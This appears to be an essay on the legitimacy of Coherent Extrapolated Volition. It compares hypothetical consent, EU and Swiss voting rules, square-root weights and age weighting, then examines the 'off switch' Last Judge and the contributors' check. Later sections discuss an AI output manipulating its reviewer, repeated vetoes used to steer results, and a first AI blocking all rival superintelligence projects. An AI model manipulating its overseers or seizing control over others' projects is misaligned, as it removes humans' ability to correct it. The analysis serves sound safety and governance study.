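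Ronald Dworkin made the standard objection in a 1970s essay on Rawls, where he argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you did not know it was valuable, but nobody asked. If you discover its value on Tuesday, the fact that you would have agreed on Monday does not entitle a buyer to the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

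CEV reverses the example, since it relies on what people would accept if they knew more, but the argument still fails. Suppose you refuse to sell a painting, and someone can prove that with full information you would have sold it to him. He has given you an excellent reason to reconsider, but he still may not take the painting and leave the money.

Defenders of CEV can reply that actual votes also rest on error. People vote for policies that will not do what they expect, and Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea because people's decisions don't match their volitions. Defenders can then ask why a mistaken "yes" should bind someone when an informed one does not. This reply works against the claim that voting is valuable because it reveals what people want. But voting also has other merits: voters choose to cast their votes, can find out how they were counted, and can campaign to reverse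 a result they regret. People have none of these opportunities when their volitions are extrapolated wrongly.

Cynthia Stark argues in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) that hypothetical agreement cannot create a duty to obey but can create legitimacy. On her view, what people would agree to can help show that a use of power is justified, even though they have promised nothing. Her view would suit a proposal that claims no moral authority.

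Hypothetical consent is much harder to apply to a close result. If 99% of people would accept a measure after reflection, it has something like hypothetical consent. If only 60 out of 100 would accept it, the other 40 have not consented to it, even hypothetically. They might have consented to majority rule, but then the extrapolation has to show that they would accept majority rule with this base and this reading date, knowing that they would lose. Adding 30 newcomers can change which side has the majority without changing whether any of the original 100 people consent to the measure.

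Estlund argues that someone can be under an authority they have refused, an idea he calls normative consent. In his example, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks that refusing was wrong, and that the passenger is therefore under the attendant's authority just as if he had agreed. An AI preventing human extinction might have authority over someone who objected, on similar grounds. The encyclopedia raises the related question of whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when threats to life are enormous, the evidence is robust and democracy is failing to act. But none of this would give the AI authority to then choose between two tolerable futures, because it isn't wrong to refuse one of those.

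### Counting countries as well as people

Many institutions deliberately weaken the effect of numbers by counting territories as well as people. In the Council of the European Union, national ministers normally pass a proposal from the European Commission if at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) support it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. States with more than 35% of the population can block a proposal only if there are at least four of them, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do so on their own, even though they have about 47% of the population.

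The case for this rule is that a few large countries can't impose a law on the others or easily stop one. The case against it is that it gives the smallest countries a great deal of power. The thirteen smallest contain just under 10% of the EU's people, but they can defeat a proposal by voting against it, because only 14 states are then left in favour. The European Parliament also gives small countries extra weight. In his chapter of Bowman's collection, Axel Gosseries notes that each Maltese member represented about 80,000 inhabitants in 2019, while each German member represented more than 850,000.

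An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a double majority, meaning more than half of all votes cast and more than half of the 23 cantonal votes. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad, but it failed because it won only 8½ cantonal votes.

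This rule helped reassure the small, mostly Catholic cantons that had lost a civil war shortly before the federal constitution of 1848. It still prevents the cities from rewriting the constitution on their own, but its effect has grown as the cantons' populations have diverged. The canton of Zurich had about 17 times as many inhabitants as Uri in 1850 and has over 40 times as many now, yet each still has one cantonal vote. Those who accepted the compromise in 1848 could not have known how unequal it would become.

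The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed a middle course in 1946. He wanted each citizen to have the same chance of affecting a decision that national delegates make on their behalf. In a country of n voters who are each equally likely to vote either way, the chance that one vote decides the national result is roughly:

√(2 ÷ πn)

That chance is about one in 1,250 with a million voters and one in 12,500 with 100 million. Each voter in a country with a hundred times as many voters therefore has a tenth of the chance. To compensate, that country's delegate should have ten times (the square root of a hundred) as much power. Germany has about 150 times Malta's population, so by this rule it should have about 12 times Malta's power. In 2007, Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for the EU to adopt a square-root system.

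The rule rests on a clear principle and makes sense for countries whose people are divided on most questions. But real voters don't vote at random like tossed coins, and if everyone in a country wants the same thing, the square root undercounts the larger country. Suppose country P has 64 people who all favour plan X, while Q has 36 and R has 25 who all favour plan Y. The table shows which plan each rule would choose, and how large or small P would have to become to change the outcome.

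| Rule | Outcome | Change in P that alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | X, by 64 to 61 | Y wins if P falls below 61 |
| Majority of countries | Y, by 2 to 1 | None |
| Majority of both | No decision | Y wins if P falls below 61 |
| 55% of countries with 65% of people | No decision | Y wins if P falls to 32 or fewer |
| Square-root weights | Y, by 11 to 8 | X wins if P grows beyond 121 |

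Under square-root weights, P's weight grows with its population, but more slowly. These weights are also replication invariant, because if every country became four times as large, every weight would double. Their drawback is that 61 people defeat 64 in the example, even though each country is unanimous. Extrapolation might make such cases more common if it brought the views of each group's members closer together.

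All these systems are difficult to apply to CEV because someone has to choose the units. Most Swiss cantons and all EU members existed before the rules did, but humanity has no such list of founding members. A designer who gave the world's countries equal votes would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same weight as India.

### Five methods compared

| Method | Numbers | Dates | Appeal | Reversal |
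|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | One extra supporter can decide a close vote | Later votes include people who have since come of age | Courts, protests and campaigns | A later majority |
| Entrenched constitution | Small changes rarely matter | Early decisions outlast the people who made them | Courts interpret the text | A large majority, or nobody in the case of some clauses |
| Federal double majority | Growth concentrated in one territory has less effect | Territories keep their votes while their populations drift apart | Courts and negotiation | A new double majority |
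| Randomly chosen citizens' assembly | Chance can outweigh a small majority | Members reflect the population at the time of the draw | Parliament or voters can usually reject the advice | A new assembly or vote |
| CEV | Even people who take no part can alter a close result | The people alive at the start shape every later stage | Checks before the start, then only what the AI infers | Whatever the current procedure finds that people would want |

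An ordinary vote is the most sensitive of the five to small changes in the electorate, but it is easy to repeat, which makes up for this. Losing a referendum by one vote is tolerable partly because there may be another on the same question.

Constitutions trade that flexibility for security. Amending the United States Constitution requires the agreement of 38 of the 50 states, so the thirteen smallest, with less than 5% of the population, can block a change that all the others want. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids any amendment that would affect its protection of human dignity. Courts can still reinterpret old words as society changes, which gives people who were not alive at the founding some influence, though much less than Jefferson's nineteen-year limit on laws would have given them.

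In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence and then make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 members besides its chair, and its recommendation to liberalise abortion law led to a referendum that voters passed by 66% to 34%. A group this small is an unreliable guide to public opinion when the public is closely divided. If 52% of the public would favour a plan after deliberating, a random sample of 99 has roughly a one in three chance of having a majority against it. At 60%, the chance falls to about 2%. A minority that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no members in the sample. These errors would matter a great deal if the assembly's decisions were final, which is a good reason to let voters make the final decision.

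People affected by CEV could object to what it did. Yudkowsky writes that "if we scream, the rules change," and that the rules change in advance if people would predictably scream later. This could be faster than any court. But the AI would have to decide whether the objections showed a real mistake or a failure to appreciate a good result. The other four methods leave that judgment to someone other than the body whose decision is disputed, or at least to a new vote.

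Ordinary electorates exclude children and usually foreigners, but CEV would include both, which counts in its favour. New Caledonia's long dispute over its electoral roll could not arise under CEV, because moving between countries would not change whose preferences count. But CEV's results would be the hardest to reverse, and elsewhere the chance of reversal makes dependence on numbers and dates tolerable.

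### Whether older people should count for less

If legitimacy depends on how far a decision affects people, an eighty-year-old's preferences might seem to deserve less weight than a twenty-year-old's. Gosseries takes this idea seriously. Democracies already deny the vote to most people under 18 and often give less say to citizens who live abroad. These practices show that unequal weight is not unthinkable, though they don't show that it would be right to count older people for less.

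Gosseries's more promising argument compares old age with emigration. Many countries limit the voting rights of citizens who have left, probably because they are less likely to be affected by the results. Gosseries gives three reasons why being affected might matter. People know more about policies they have experienced, they take more care over decisions they will have to live with, and they need a vote to protect themselves. Past residence mainly supports the first reason. Future residence matters more for the other two, and older people can expect less of it. The argument does not assume that old people have worse judgment.

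Followed strictly, the argument would weight people's preferences by their remaining life expectancy. In a rich country, a twenty-year-old can expect to live about another sixty years and an eighty-year-old about nine, so the younger person would have nearly seven times as much weight. Women would have more weight than men of the same age because they live longer, and members of advantaged racial groups would have more than others. Few people who find the argument attractive would accept these differences.

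A second argument for giving the young extra weight is that it would partly compensate those who will die early, since someone who lives to ninety votes in many more elections than someone who dies at thirty. Gosseries doubts that this inequality is unfair. He compares voting to food aid, which people need only while they are alive, and contrasts it with a pension, where someone who dies early has paid in without getting much back. He also points out that this argument conflicts with the first, which gives young people more weight because they will be around for longer.

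His strongest objection is that a reduced vote could damage older people's self-respect in societies where many of them already feel excluded. He would therefore want good evidence that young and old differ, and for the right reason. If opinions change predictably with age, today's old may be a better guide to what today's young will want in forty years than the young themselves are, and cutting the weight of older voters would then defeat its purpose.

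CEV weakens the case for age weighting. Extrapolation could include what a young person would think "after growing up for fifty years" (Yudkowsky's phrase), so the designer would not have to approximate those views by adjusting weights. And if a superintelligence ended ageing, an eighty-year-old might have as long a future as anyone. The argument that people should count for more if they will live in the future longer would then support giving weight to people not yet born, who have none in CEV.

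### When 80% want to exclude 20%

Minorities can usually tolerate losing because they may win later. A group with 20% of the population could persuade some of its opponents, find allies on other questions, or grow. If it grew by 2% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed the same, it would be as large as the rest of the population in about 70 years. Minorities therefore have reason for hope as well as fear when results depend on numbers.

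In Yudkowsky's example, 80% of people vote to exclude the other 20% from the base. He imagines that, even after reflection, only the 20% care about being kind. Once excluded, they can no longer hope to change the result by growing in number or persuading others. Alternatively, the majority might vote to make sure that the 20% grow up selfish too.

The exclusions could continue. Out of 100 people, 80 could exclude the other 20, and then 64 of those 80 could exclude the other 16. If those 16 saw this coming, they would vote against the first exclusion, but it would still pass by 64 to 36.

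None of the accounts of legitimacy supports this result, even though a large majority wants it. Christiano argues that a democratic majority loses its authority when it takes away some people's equal standing, because that standing gave its decisions authority. On the reliability account, 80% agreement is weak evidence when everyone who agrees stands to gain. John Stuart Mill raised the same concern when he wrote that no sectional interest should be strong enough to win without help from people with higher motives. The excluded people would also not consent.

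Some exclusions could be reasonable. If a trillion copies of one person had entered the base by mistake, removing them would be a correction. A designer who wanted to forbid unreasonable exclusions and permit reasonable ones would need to specify the difference before knowing which groups might be involved.

### Refusing to write in rights

The obvious protection is a right that no majority can remove. Christian Rovner pressed Yudkowsky on this because he was uncomfortable that CEV did not rule out the 80% case. Yudkowsky replied that people who believe in an inalienable right think it holds whatever anyone else believes, but the AI can discover the right only by asking people. If most of them do not believe in it after reflection, the programmers can protect it only by overruling them, which he compared to taking over the world. He and the al-Qaeda programmers in his thought experiment would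 each object if the other wrote their own list of rights into the machine.

This is a strong argument against a long list, and any error in it might last forever. But Yudkowsky also expected most people to say afterwards that some rights should never have depended on a vote. If he is right, leaving those rights out exposes people to a danger that nearly all of them would have wanted to avoid.

A right to remain in the base differs from the other rights Yudkowsky had in mind. It would not settle whether property, privacy or libertarianism was correct, and it would preserve the ability of the people most likely to notice a mistake to correct it. Yudkowsky says that the starting procedure should not begin with irreversible steps, and expelling a fifth of humanity is one. But the same principle also counts against the right, because the right would make it impossible ever to remove the trillion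 copies.

So a designer has to make a substantive choice. Leaving out the right lets a majority decide who counts. Including it lets the designer decide when fixing the base, but people could at least inspect and argue about that choice beforehand.

### A judge with an off switch

Yudkowsky's alternative is to let somebody stop the process but not direct it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. Before the AI starts irrevocably, the programmers could abandon the process, vote to abandon it, or leave the decision to the Last Judge, who can only say yes or no. He objected to any further control, telling Rovner that "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce".

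The Arbital account uses an example to explain why someone might need to inspect a CEV's output. Suppose the ancient Greeks built a CEV and refused on principle to look at what it produced. A technical mistake might then turn their world into paperclips. But if they did look, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and override a good result. Arbital suggests letting one person look and send back a single digit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. That person might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else. The output could even manipulate whoever reads it.

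A veto of this kind works better for stopping disasters than for judging strange but good futures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible results would be disastrous. The judge stops 95 of those but also rejects 270 of the 900 good ones because they look alarming. Among the results that go ahead, the risk of disaster falls from 10% to under 1%, but humanity loses nearly a third of the good outcomes. This tradeoff is well worth making if a rejection means only a delay, but not if a careless rival is about to finish another machine.

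The off switch can also be used to steer the result if the programmers are allowed to try again. A judge who would approve half of all plausible results has an 87.5% chance of seeing an acceptable one within three attempts, and would almost certainly see one within sixteen. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries therefore reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

In the 80% case, the outcome would depend on who the judge was. A judge from the 20% would presumably stop the process, while one from the 80% might see nothing wrong. The veto makes the procedure safer, which matters on the reliability account. But it does nothing to give people an equal say, because one person can block what everyone else wants and cannot be overruled.

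### The contributors' check

Arbital's later design replaces the judge's personal reaction with an extrapolated one. The AI first works out everyone's CEV. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and checks whether they would find the result too horrible to allow. They may approve or reject it but not amend it. If they reject it, the AI falls back on extrapolating everyone again without their disregard for other people. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

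Two further rules are meant to prevent people from gaming the check. The AI removes any worry about the check from the first extrapolation, so that people do not adjust their wishes to get past the contributors. It also removes from the contributors' judgment any thought that the fallback might suit them better, because they are supposed to judge only whether a result is intolerable.

This is better than one person's unreflective horror, and the fallback keeps everyone in the base. If the kind 20% rejected a plan to exclude them, the fallback might well prevent it.

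A check by the contributors works only if their views differ from everyone else's. If 80% of a population supported the exclusion, a random sample of 1,000 people from it would almost certainly approve the exclusion too. An unrepresentative group might catch the error, but it would have no better claim to speak for humanity than any other small group. Weighting votes by contribution makes this problem worse, because a funder who accounted for 60% of the project could decide both votes alone.

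Arbital's defence is that the contributors are only declining to help: "Our own power may not be used against us". Yudkowsky likewise says there are things he would refuse to help people get even if they coherently wanted them. Anyone may refuse to build a machine for a purpose they find monstrous without thereby ruling the people who wanted it. The defence holds as long as those people remain free to build their own. But Arbital recommends attempting CEV only with a second AI, after a more limited first one has removed the immediate danger from other projects. If the first AI did that by stopping everyone else from building a superintelligence, nobody else could build what the contributors had refused to build.
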